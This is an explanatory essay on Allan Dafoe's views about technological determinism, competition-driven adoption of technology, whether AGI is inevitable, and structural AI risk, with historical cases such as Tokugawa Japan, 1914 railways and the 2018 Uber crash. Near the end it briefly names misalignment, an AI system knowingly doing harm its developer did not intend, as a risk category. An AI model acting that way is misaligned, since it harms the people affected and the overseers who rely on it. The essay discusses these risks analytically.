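# Allan Dafoe on Technological Determinism and Steering AI Development

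## What technological determinism means and why scholars rejected it

Technological determinism is a family of views about history. Its proponents stress how far technology develops on its own course and how far it then shapes society. People have little control over either process in "hard" versions and more in "soft" ones. Historians and sociologists of technology have mostly used the phrase as an accusation. The political scientist Allan Dafoe thinks they lost something useful by rejecting the idea.

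Dafoe was a professor at Yale before 2016, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe*, and then founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at the University of Oxford. GovAI's *Team* page lists him in 2026 as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He makes his argument about technology and control in three texts: the article *On Technological Determinism* (2015), a 2019 article on AI risk that he wrote with Remco Zwetsloot for the website Lawfare, and a long interview with Rob Wiblin, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on 14 February 2025.

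The 2015 article opens with the question of who, if anyone, controls technological change. Dafoe says that as an undergraduate he came to doubt the natural answer, which is that everyone has a little control and history is the sum of their individual efforts. Those efforts can have what economists call general equilibrium effects, where a change in one place leads to adjustments elsewhere that may cancel or amplify it. For example, when a city widens a road to relieve congestion, new drivers may fill the extra lane. If much of history works like that, the results of people's efforts can be very different from what they were trying to achieve.

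Dafoe wanted to explain long-run patterns that seem to occur regardless of anyone's plans. One example is the economies of Germany and Japan, which he says returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of their devastation. Over much longer periods, the maximum energy that any civilisation can process has risen, and so have the height of its buildings, the durability of its materials and the speed of its transport. He quotes the writer Robert Wright, who says archaeologists notice that "the deeper you dig, the simpler the society whose remains you find".

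Some of the patterns were also unwelcome. The spread of farming probably left the median person less healthy for thousands of years. This counts against the idea that history adds up what people want, but it doesn't show that people had no choices. Each family may have had good reason to plant crops once its neighbours had, and all of them may still have ended up worse off.

### The quarrel

Several well-known writers of the 1960s to 1980s went much further. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, roughly the takeover of life by whatever works most efficiently. Ellul thought people still make choices, but under pressure that forces them to choose the efficient method. Lewis Mumford, an American critic and historian, described "the Machine", in which human beings serve as cogs. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about technology as autonomous.

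Later scholars found technological determinism too vague. They used archives and workshop visits to follow particular inventions month by month, and saw them being shaped by engineers, customers and officials, who had rival ideas about what each invention was for and often took it down dead ends. The bicycle became a favourite case. Early makers had no settled picture of what a bicycle should be. The high front wheel suited young men who wanted speed, but it suited few riders who wanted to avoid falling off. The materials alone did not determine which group's wishes would prevail. This approach is called social constructivism, the view that social groups, their ideas and their choices determine what a technology becomes.

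Dafoe met this rejection himself when he began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department prominent in this kind of work. He hoped to explain the big patterns, but his teachers told him that his project was technological determinism, a straw man that no serious person believed.

Dafoe later checked how general this attitude was. According to the data record for his *On Technological Determinism*, he searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" in three leading journals of the field (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*) and took the 20 highest-ranked results from each. In the article, he concludes that "technological determinism" is mostly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain kinds of claim.

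Sixty references from three such journals are decent evidence of how one scholarly community uses a word, but weaker evidence of what scholars believe. The search would miss an economist or a historian of long-run growth who thinks technology drives social change, because such a person has little reason to publish in these journals and even less reason to adopt a label that works as an insult.

Scholars also rejected technological determinism on moral grounds. A factory owner who says "we have no choice, everyone is automating" is excusing a decision, and constructivists wanted to hold the owner responsible for it. Dafoe notes that critics now make the same complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI better than skilled humans at most tasks. They argue that when companies talk as though AGI is inevitable, citizens lose the sense that they could want something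 else. Dafoe replies that people who hope to change history need an accurate idea of what they can change, or they will spend their effort where the system fully counteracts it.

Both points have some force, but they concern the effects of believing in determinism rather than whether it is true. Dafoe now works at an AI laboratory, where a belief in inevitability is convenient, but he worked out the theory years earlier in his doctoral thesis.

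### A milder definition

The determinism that Dafoe defends is a matter of degree. He describes a continuum and rejects the positions at both ends. At one end, technology develops by itself and transforms society, and people have no influence over either process. At the other, people freely decide what every technology will be and do, and the technology itself has no influence. He uses "technological determinism" for claims that put more emphasis than others in the debate on technology's tendency to develop autonomously and to shape society.

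These two tendencies are separable, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Someone might think that inventions arrive in a more or less fixed order but that each society can do as it likes with them. It is also possible to think that inventors could have produced quite different machines, but that whichever ones they produced would have changed how everyone lived.

Dafoe also has an unusual definition of technology, based on function rather than on a class of physical objects. A technique, an institution or a whole system counts as technology insofar as it does a job. On this view, an army's muskets belong together with the drill, the powder supply and the tax office that pays for them. Scholars call such a combination of tools, skills, habits and institutions a sociotechnical system.

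Dafoe's broad definition of technology helps him answer the objection that critics can't find a machine that does the determining. The claim becomes that some arrangements work better than others and that this difference has effects whatever people think of it, which doesn't require a physical object with a will. But if tax offices and drill manuals count as technology, then much of society is already technology, and "technology shapes society" comes close to meaning "society shapes society". A determinist who uses this definition has to specify, in each case, which functional arrangement is supposed to have changed what else.

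### From boulevards to Moore's law

Dafoe sorts the claims that go under the name of determinism by how much room each leaves for human control.

The mildest is technological politics, the idea that people can pursue political aims through what they build. In nineteenth-century Paris, the government cut long, straight boulevards through the city, partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. Anyone who later considered rebelling had to take the street plan into account. A more famous story, which Dafoe is careful to call alleged, is that the New York planner Robert Moses had bridges built too low for buses so that Black residents without cars could not get to the beach. The boulevards are the more reliable example. People have plenty of control in such cases, but those who commission a street have much more of it than those who walk down it.

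With technological momentum, people control a technology mostly through the choices they made in the past. Once they have built a system, they keep extending it because of sunk costs, the money and effort they cannot get back. Americans laid out their cities for cars, for example, and now find it hard to create dense, walkable centres.

Dafoe accepts that technological momentum exists but suspects that scholars overuse the idea. People sometimes claim that electric cars, or wind and solar power, could have won much earlier if someone had invested in them. He thinks the winning path was often more viable and would probably have won anyway. Wiblin suggested a middle position, that early investment might have brought electric cars forward by five or ten years. If momentum explains why petrol cars won, a different decision around 1900 could have changed the outcome, whereas if costs and benefits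 explain it, there was never much of a decision to make. Dafoe's doubts about momentum therefore move him towards the deterministic end of his own continuum.

Technologies also have unintended consequences. American ranchers bought barbed wire in the 1870s to keep cattle in, and Hiram Maxim built his automatic machine gun in the following decade. By the First World War, the two together had made it ruinous to attack across open ground, and armies whose generals had planned for quick offensives spent years in trench warfare that no one had chosen. Winner pictured humanity adrift on a sea of such effects, carried one way and then another by each new invention. Dafoe sees some truth in this, but adds that people usually come to understand a technology after some years and adapt to it. Winner's picture is also an odd sort of determinism, because people who are adrift lack control but aren't on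 a fixed course.

People seem to have the least control over technology where it follows what looks like an inner logic. Moore's law is the standard example. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to about two years. At that rate, the number grows roughly a thousandfold in two decades. The regularity impresses Dafoe as much as the speed. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, the points fall so close to a straight line that engineers could predict them years ahead. He compares Moore's law with the scaling laws of AI, which relate a model's size and training to how well it predicts its data.

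He also thinks the order of inventions has a logic. It is hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power. The basic method for training neural networks existed long before it had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so in his view somebody would very likely have found the method before long, even if nobody had earlier.

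A constructivist can explain Moore's law as the result of shared expectations. For years the chip industry published a roadmap of targets, and companies invested to hit them because they expected their rivals to do so. On this view, progress was steady because thousands of people believed in the plan and carried it out. This seems to explain the steady pace well, but it does less to explain why the targets were attainable. The industry could not have met a target of doubling transistor counts every month, even if everyone had believed in it. Both belief and physics shaped the trend, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

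### The argument from scale

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study technology closely, through interviews and the records of a single project, tend to conclude that outcomes depend on individuals and ideas. Scholars who compare whole societies over centuries tend towards determinism. He calls this pattern a robust finding about the literature.

Some constructivists have an explanation ready: people who stand that far from the evidence can easily mistake an abstraction for an actor. Dafoe thinks this unfair. In his view there are different things to be seen at different scales, and a method suited to one scale will tend to miss what is happening at the other. An ethnographer in a chip laboratory sees arguments, abandoned designs and lucky guesses. An economist with fifty years of data sees a straight line. Both have described the chip industry correctly. (It is also possible that scholars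 pick the method that suits what they already believe, in which case the correlation reveals more about scholars than about technology.)

Dafoe illustrates the point with an imaginary science of waves. One group of researchers studies how wind ripples the surface of the water. Another throws rocks in and measures the waves that spread out. Then an eccentric reports that, all over the world, the water is highest when the Moon is overhead and lowest when the Moon is on the horizon, but cannot explain how the Moon could move the sea. The other researchers know a good deal about how waves form, and none of it involves the Moon, so they wrongly dismiss "Moon determinism".

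Galileo made this mistake when he scolded Kepler for believing that the Moon governed the tides, an idea that sounded to him like magic. Newton's theory of gravity supplied the mechanism decades later. So Dafoe's analogy does show that a pattern can be real even if no one can yet explain it, and that detailed knowledge of small causes doesn't rule out a large one. He grants that the lack of a mechanism remains a challenge for determinists.

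The analogy with tides cannot establish that history follows similarly predictable patterns. Anyone can check the Moon's effect on tides twice a day in harbours around the world, but a historian of civilisation has only one world to study. Societies in that world constantly copied one another, and the historian can choose which trends to count after seeing how they turned out. Dafoe's examples are mostly things that grew, but other things stopped growing. Airline passengers today, for example, travel more slowly than Concorde passengers did in 1976.

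The analogy also gives no reason to expect a trend to last. We trust next year's tide tables because we know what causes the tides and that the Moon will still be there. We have no such assurance about Moore's law, since transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms and chipmakers have found each new doubling slower and more expensive than earlier ones. We cannot tell from the chart alone when the trend will slow. We also need to know what has sustained it, which Dafoe suggests is economic and military competition.

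## How competition makes technology hard to refuse

Dafoe calls his theory military-economic adaptationism. He argues that military and economic competition pushes societies towards whatever technology helps them compete, even if few people in those societies would have chosen to live that way.

In the 2015 article, Dafoe sets out three conditions under which the theory applies. Groups have to compete intensely for a long time. New technology has to make new arrangements possible, such as another way of running an army or a factory. Some of these arrangements have to give the groups that adopt them an advantage over groups that don't. People still make all the decisions, but competition affects which decisions last.

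Where the conditions hold, Dafoe expects advantageous arrangements to spread, because the groups that have them gain territory, people and money at the expense of others. He calls this differential proliferation. He also expects groups that are falling behind to adapt by changing their habits. Long-run trends appear only if competition keeps selecting for the same trait. If wars favour huge conscript armies in one century and small professional ones in the next, army size shows no lasting trend, even if competition is fierce throughout. Energy use is more likely to show one, since more usable energy helps in almost any contest.

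In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe describes several levels of selection. People are free to make a new kind of art, but to spread it everywhere they need money and not too much opposition from other groups. Whole ways of life face harder limits, because they have to support themselves economically and eventually survive a hostile neighbour. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe placed the natural environment at the top, because even a society that wins its wars can exhaust its land.

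The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device merely opens a door and compels no one to enter. Dafoe agrees that it opens a door, but says that military-economic competition forces us through it. Many groups can ignore a new weapon or machine until one uses it to gain an edge. The rest then have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

### Adapting to a threat in advance

Dafoe thinks constructivists missed how military competition forces reform, partly because wars are rare in any one person's working life. An ethnographer who spends two years in a government ministry will probably not see a foreign army force a reform. Dafoe explains how competition can still drive reform through vicarious selection, which means adapting in advance to an expected pressure. The term comes from the history of aviation, where engineers test wings in a wind tunnel so that bad designs fail there instead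 of in flight. Officials can similarly study a neighbour's army and reform their own before it loses a battle.

The wind tunnel works because engineers know a lot about air, but officials know much less about their rivals and may adapt to a threat that isn't there. In 1939 physicists urged the American government to look into atomic bombs because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, and Allied investigators had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the Americans still finished the bomb.

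This could show how strong competition is, since even an imagined competitor was enough, but it could equally show that beliefs were the cause. Dafoe admits that where people have internalised a threat, a critic can attribute their behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. The distinction matters because better information can correct a mistaken belief but can't do much about a rival who really is arming.

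### A gap of one percentage point

A small difference in growth can become a large pressure. In an invented example (not Dafoe's), two societies start with economies of equal size. One has customs it values that slow its economy a little, so it grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent. After *t* years, the faster-growing economy is (1.03/1.02)^*t* times the size of the slower one.

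After 25 years the faster society's economy is only 28 per cent larger than the slower one's, but it is about 2.7 times as large after 100 years and about 7 times as large after 200. If the faster society spends 3 per cent of its income on its army, the slower one has to spend 8 per cent to match it after one century and 21 per cent after two. The slower society's own economy is seven times bigger after a century than it was at the start, and its only problem is that its neighbour has grown faster.

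The gap arose because only one society held back, so a rule that binds both to 2 per cent removes it. Each society therefore has a reason to want the rule and a reason to break it.

In practice, growth rates don't hold steady for two centuries, and a society that is behind can often catch up by copying, which is cheaper than inventing. But copying is what Dafoe means by adaptation, and it may require the society to give up the customs it was trying to keep.

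### Japan and the gun

Dafoe doesn't think Moore's law and similar trends are enough evidence for his theory, so he looked for a community that had deliberately resisted competitive pressure. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868.

Japan had taken to guns quickly. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, by MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, describes how Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm in 1543 showed their muskets to the lord of the southern island of Tanegashima. He immediately bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. Guns were then important in the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa to power. In Dafoe's telling, the new regime brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the country had forgotten how to make them. For roughly two centuries, Japan remained a feudal society led by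 the samurai and wanted little to do with foreigners.

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind, and demonstrated his cannon. He said he would come back in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese had made a real choice about technology, but it could last only as long as the West chose not to force a different one on them. Wiblin points out that the sea had given them this freedom, since on the steppes of Asia they would have had to worry about invasion all along.

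Historians dispute the first half of the story, that Japan gave up the gun. The American writer Noel Perrin popularised it in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians reject Perrin's account and that both peasants and warriors kept guns. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, finds that guns were surprisingly common in villages, where people thought of them as farm tools for scaring off or killing animals that damaged crops. Villagers and officials came to see guns clearly as weapons only from the 1840s, when they grew anxious about masterless samurai and other disorderly people. Gunsmiths also kept supplying the shogunate, according to MLIT. In the early nineteenth century, a Dutch visitor described a marching party that carried many matchlock guns with their fuses lit.

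The Japanese owned fewer guns by the eighteenth century. The historian Peter Lorge, quoted in the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, explains that the shogunate had cut off the daimyo, the regional lords, from firearms, and so had no need to produce them itself.

Dafoe's point about Perry still holds. Japan still relied on matchlocks when Western navies had steam engines and shell-firing guns, and it couldn't close that gap in a year. Lorge's explanation also supports the theory, because demand for guns fell when military competition inside Japan stopped. But Dafoe can no longer use Japan as an example of a people who chose a way of life over a useful weapon, because a regime that keeps guns away from its rivals is pursuing military advantage in the usual way. Japan also stayed largely out of the arms race for more than two centuries, so the theory can be right about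 the eventual outcome but explain little about how some eight generations lived before then.

### Britain's power stations

Dafoe takes his other case from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain used to generate its electricity in small local power stations, mostly under local control. Hughes argued that this suited British ideas of democracy better than one big national system would. The local stations were also expensive, and the British accepted the cost until the pressure of war made it excessive.

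Dafoe dates this to the First World War in his article but to the Second in the interview. The earlier date fits better. Parliament created a board to build a national grid in 1926, and the board had most of it running by the mid-1930s, so the grid can't have been a response to the Second World War. The First World War had been over for eight years when Parliament acted, so peacetime arguments about cheap power may also have played a part. The case is decent evidence that people give up a political preference once its disadvantages are large enough, but weaker evidence that it takes a war to make them do so.

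### Where the pressure is weak

Wiblin objects that the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, surely doesn't design its cities or set its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe accepts much of this. He says that military competition has declined a lot and that the world has much more of a common culture than it did 300 years ago, but he maintains that the fear of falling behind an adversary can still push a country into reforms.

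In the article, he calls regulated markets the least deterministic setting. Firms in such markets may compete fiercely, but a government decides which advantages count. If the law effectively stops factories from dumping waste in the river, a firm can't beat its rivals by dumping. States have no comparable authority above them.

Dafoe also warns that theories like his risk becoming "just so" stories, such as Rudyard Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots. A clever person can think of an advantage to explain why any arrangement spread. Vicarious selection makes this easier, because it lets the theorist appeal to competition even when no competitor is present. A fair test would name an arrangement's advantage first, then check whether societies sheltered from competition adopt the arrangement later than exposed ones. Japan and Britain are useful illustrations, but they can't test the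 theory, since Dafoe picked them because they fit.

A fair test would also include technologies that people refused. American utilities almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors after the 1970s, and Germany closed its last three in 2023, but the US Navy kept running reactors in its submarines and aircraft carriers. This is roughly what Dafoe's theory predicts, because voters and regulators could refuse nuclear power in a civilian market, while the Navy had rivals to worry about.

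Weapons are a harder test of whether countries can refuse a technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. Many governments that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's instead, and signed a treaty under which their neighbours gave up the option too. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States seems to have lost little by its restraint, perhaps because biological weapons add little to the power of a country with a nuclear arsenal.

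These refusals lasted where the military advantage was small or an agreement also restrained rivals, so they fit the theory better than they first appear to. Still, there were too many of them, and they lasted too long, to support the claim that people always build whatever is useful. Restraint was probably also more common than the historical evidence suggests, since a technology that nobody built leaves few records.

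### Is AGI inevitable?

AI makes new arrangements possible, and both companies and armies expect to gain from them. It is less clear that the competition is the kind Dafoe's theory requires. AI companies compete intensely, but in markets that governments can regulate, where the theory leaves the most room for choice. The rivalry between the United States and China comes closer to meeting his first condition, because no government has authority over both countries.

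That rivalry in AI is also young. Competition took decades or centuries to change Japan and Britain, but governments are making decisions about AI within a few years, based largely on forecasts. They could misjudge a rival's programme as badly as the Americans misjudged Germany's. But if AI can give one side a decisive advantage within a few years, the slower side won't have two centuries before it suffers the consequences.

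Dafoe's view that the cost of computing sets a time window for AI breakthroughs applies better to ideas than to finished systems. A doctoral student can test a new training method on a small model, but only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models, and governments know which organisations they are. So even if someone was bound to discover how to build AGI, it might still never be built.

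Dafoe also thinks people will probably choose general systems over narrow ones in more and more domains. He sees why some people would prefer to build more systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which takes nobody's job because it does something humans could not do. But the best language model for poetry has often been the best one for emails and history as well, because what a model learns from one subject helps it with others. He treats this as an empirical pattern that could change. A coding model may not need to know much history, and developers might later remove most of that knowledge to make the model smaller and more efficient. Competition would then favour the narrower system.

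Critics object that this reasoning takes the goal for granted. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue that building autonomous systems that outperform humans in more and more fields is only one vision of AI, and one that tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. They prefer systems that add to human creativity and cooperation, an approach they say also has a long history. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites researchers who question the scientific standing of claims about AGI, and others who dispute the concepts of intelligence and generality that AGI depends on.

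Dafoe advises spending effort where the system won't cancel it, so these critics need to show that their kind of AI could compete with the other kind, or that some rule could restrain the rivals who build it. But vicarious selection also gives them a better argument than the one about citizens losing their sense of choice. If each laboratory builds AGI because it expects the others to, then people who spread the belief that AGI is inevitable increase the pressure to build it.

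Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil go much further than Dafoe. They are behind Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and Fortune reported that all three had worked at the research group Epoch AI. Mechanize's 2025 post "The future of AI is already written" compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". The three argue that barriers will only delay the inevitable. They point out that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone papers on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish both developed intensive farming and bureaucratic states, although they had been separated for some 10,000 years.

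Simultaneous invention is good evidence that inventions come quickly once the ingredients are ready, but poor evidence about how people then use them. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed much less there than in Europe, partly because Chinese needs thousands of characters. Despite what the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common, their differences mattered a good deal when they met.

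Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this total determinism and thinks people can at least influence which technologies come first. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that it ignores how humanity's capacity to act together might change. He says humanity isn't well coordinated now but is becoming more so, and that a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose its path. This seems to be the main weakness in the Mechanize argument, which treats competition as fixed, whereas Dafoe thinks it can be stronger or weaker. Someone can also accept determinism and still dislike where it leads. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by another self-described technological determinist, warns that if governments no longer depend on their citizens' labour, those citizens may not live well.

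Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use "technological determinism" differently, to mean the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle between what AI can do and how society changes. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. Two of them had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, though both transformed society. They don't want to protect existing institutions from change, and would ask how to make clinical trials faster.

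This is more compatible with Dafoe's theory than the labels suggest, because his theory doesn't specify timing. The disagreement is probably over how long an obstacle lasts after a competitor has removed its own. A country with ten-year drug trials loses little while every other country has them too. If a neighbour safely cuts its trials to two years, patients will ask why they are still waiting, and drug companies may move across the border.

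## Structural risk: harm without misuse or malfunction

Competition can push people to use a technology dangerously, as well as to adopt it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that people worried about AI paid too little attention to this because they sorted the dangers into only two groups. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses AI unethically or to do harm on purpose, for instance by faking a video of a politician. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system does harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone.

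Both ideas focus on a single person or system at the last step before the harm. If the forger had lacked access to the software, or if an engineer had built a better vision system, the harm would probably not have happened. The usual remedies are therefore punishment and restricted access for misuse, and more careful engineering for accidents.

Structural risk comes from the incentives and circumstances around a technology, which the technology may itself have changed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely affect the risk. If one company delays a product for six months of safety tests and four rivals release theirs anyway, the public is hardly any safer. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

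### How AI changes the situation people act in

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a country could still fire after absorbing an attack. Countries keep many of these on submarines, which are hard to find. If AI became good enough at combining sensor data to track them, a government might fear losing its weapons and escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. A government that expected this could build more submarines or hide them better, so the danger is probably greatest if the tracking improves suddenly.

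Hacking creates a similar problem. Countries break into each other's networks in advance, partly for defence, and the target can't easily tell this from preparation for an attack. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, every country has more reason to break in early.

The same reasoning applies to markets. If AI gives big companies a growing advantage over small ones, a few of them may become monopolists without breaking any rule. If one company declined to expand, it would mostly leave room for another to do so.

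### How the situation changes AI

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

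The federal investigation, which ended nine months after the article appeared, complicates the case. The software never correctly identified the woman as a pedestrian and made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. So a change in one agent, the driver, might well have saved the woman's life. The incentives instead explain why Uber had so little in place to catch a mistake by the driver or the software. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because other companies tested self-driving cars in the same market without killing anyone. The pressure inside Uber seems to have mattered at least as much.

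Military competition is harder to regulate. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. He said the United States would pursue them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Several governments can hold this position sincerely and still end up with the weapons, since each has to guess what the others are building.

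On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to work towards an international agreement regulating such weapons. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most of them wanted it to be legally binding, while the United States and Russia were reluctant. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations, so the meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

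### Railways and missiles

The main historical example in the 2019 article is the railway before the First World War. European armies planned to move millions of men by train on interlocking timetables. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. But on a well-known interpretation, these plans gave an advantage to whoever mobilised first and made it very hard to mobilise partially or stop halfway, so even a defensive government had reason to hurry.

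Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. On 1 August 1914, the Kaiser wanted to send the whole German army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise such a deployment. The general in charge of the army's railways later wrote a book to show that the army could have done it. In 1913, the General Staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment. This suggests the planners made the timetables rigid, and that a different chief of staff might have left the Kaiser with a choice.

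Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours another example, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. He says the geopolitical structure led both sides into brinkmanship. He counts this as neither misuse nor an accident, because the leaders were legitimate and the weapons had no flaw.

The crisis doesn't easily pass the test of changing one agent, though. Khrushchev could have kept his missiles at home, and Kennedy turned down advisers who wanted to bomb the sites. Earlier in the interview, Dafoe says that a lot depends on the ideas and character of key individuals in a crisis. Structure can still explain why two rivals with nuclear arsenals and no authority above them were likely to have a dangerous crisis at some point, whoever led them, even if how close this one came to war depended on the people in charge.

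### A third kind of risk, or a cause of the other two?

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a "perspective" that should complement the misuse and accident perspectives. Other writers soon treated it as a separate type of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for example, lists accident, misuse and structural risks. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe called structure "kind of an upstream category". He said it doesn't exclude the other two, because social structures make accidents and misuse more or less likely.

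Whether structural risk is a separate category seems to depend on the direction of influence between AI and its environment. When pressure leads engineers to disable a brake and someone dies, structure is a cause of an accident, and listing it as a separate risk counts the same death twice. When better sensors make a nuclear-armed state nervous, harm can follow without any AI system failing or anyone misusing one, so it doesn't fit under accidents or misuse.

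Estimates of different AI risks can count the same catastrophe twice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose average estimate was a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. The survey described this risk as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Another entry, at 21.5 per cent, covered mass harm from AI's capabilities through malicious people, misaligned systems or failures. A catastrophe caused by a rushed and faulty system would belong under both, so the two figures should not be added together.

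*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, recommends going back to treating structural risk as a perspective. If people can look at any risk structurally, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but they can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would help.

Whittlestone's co-author later doubted even this, writing in a comment under the post that the categories mostly introduce "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". In the co-author's view, things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and the important thing is to remember all of them. This is good advice for studying a single disaster like the Uber crash. It is less useful for deciding who should deal with a risk, because a company can fix its own software but not an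 arms race.

### Who is to blame

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to the two older labels. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) He thinks "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unforeseeable, which excuses developers who should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, which almost nobody does. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He believes most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

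Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the words have the opposite connotations for him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

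Shah's concern resembles the constructivists' complaint about factory owners who say they have no choice. But explaining an action doesn't have to mean excusing it. A court can accept that competition led a company to disable a safety system and still make the company pay damages, and the prospect of paying them changes the next company's incentives.

The law also makes finer distinctions than accident and misuse. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five categories: intended harm, harm that is a known side effect, recklessness about a known chance of harm, negligence about a chance one should have known, and true accidents. Dafoe puts negligence under misuse, and the example he gave 80,000 Hours is a driver who causes a crash while texting. By that rule, the Uber crash was partly misuse, though most people would not describe it that way.

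### What became of the idea

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote at Google DeepMind, divides the dangers of AGI into four overlapping areas: misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend), mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms that arise among multiple people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. This definition is close to the 2019 test.

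They then leave structural risks out of the paper, because these often require new norms or institutions and an AI developer can do little about them alone. That is reasonable for a technical paper, and they say that governance is at least as important as the technical work. They also expect better alignment methods to help a little, since regulators could then require models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely. But the Uber case was meant to show, in 2019, that ordinary accidents have structural causes, and this is easier to forget now that structure has a separate heading that engineers can set aside.

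Testing a model is a poor way to find these risks. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the AI system, so examining the system is enough in principle. Finding structural risks requires examining how people deploy it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a "railroad-level eval" (an eval is a test of what a model can do or tends to do) would not have revealed what trains did to geopolitics. Engineers could have measured every rail and engine without learning anything about mobilisation in 1914. Similarly, a test might show that a model can locate submarines, but not whether a rival government will panic when it finds out. Wiblin suggests that tests could at least detect an ability that contributes to a structural risk, so governments would know where to look.

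*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses three earlier technological disasters to argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, even when no one is negligent or malicious.

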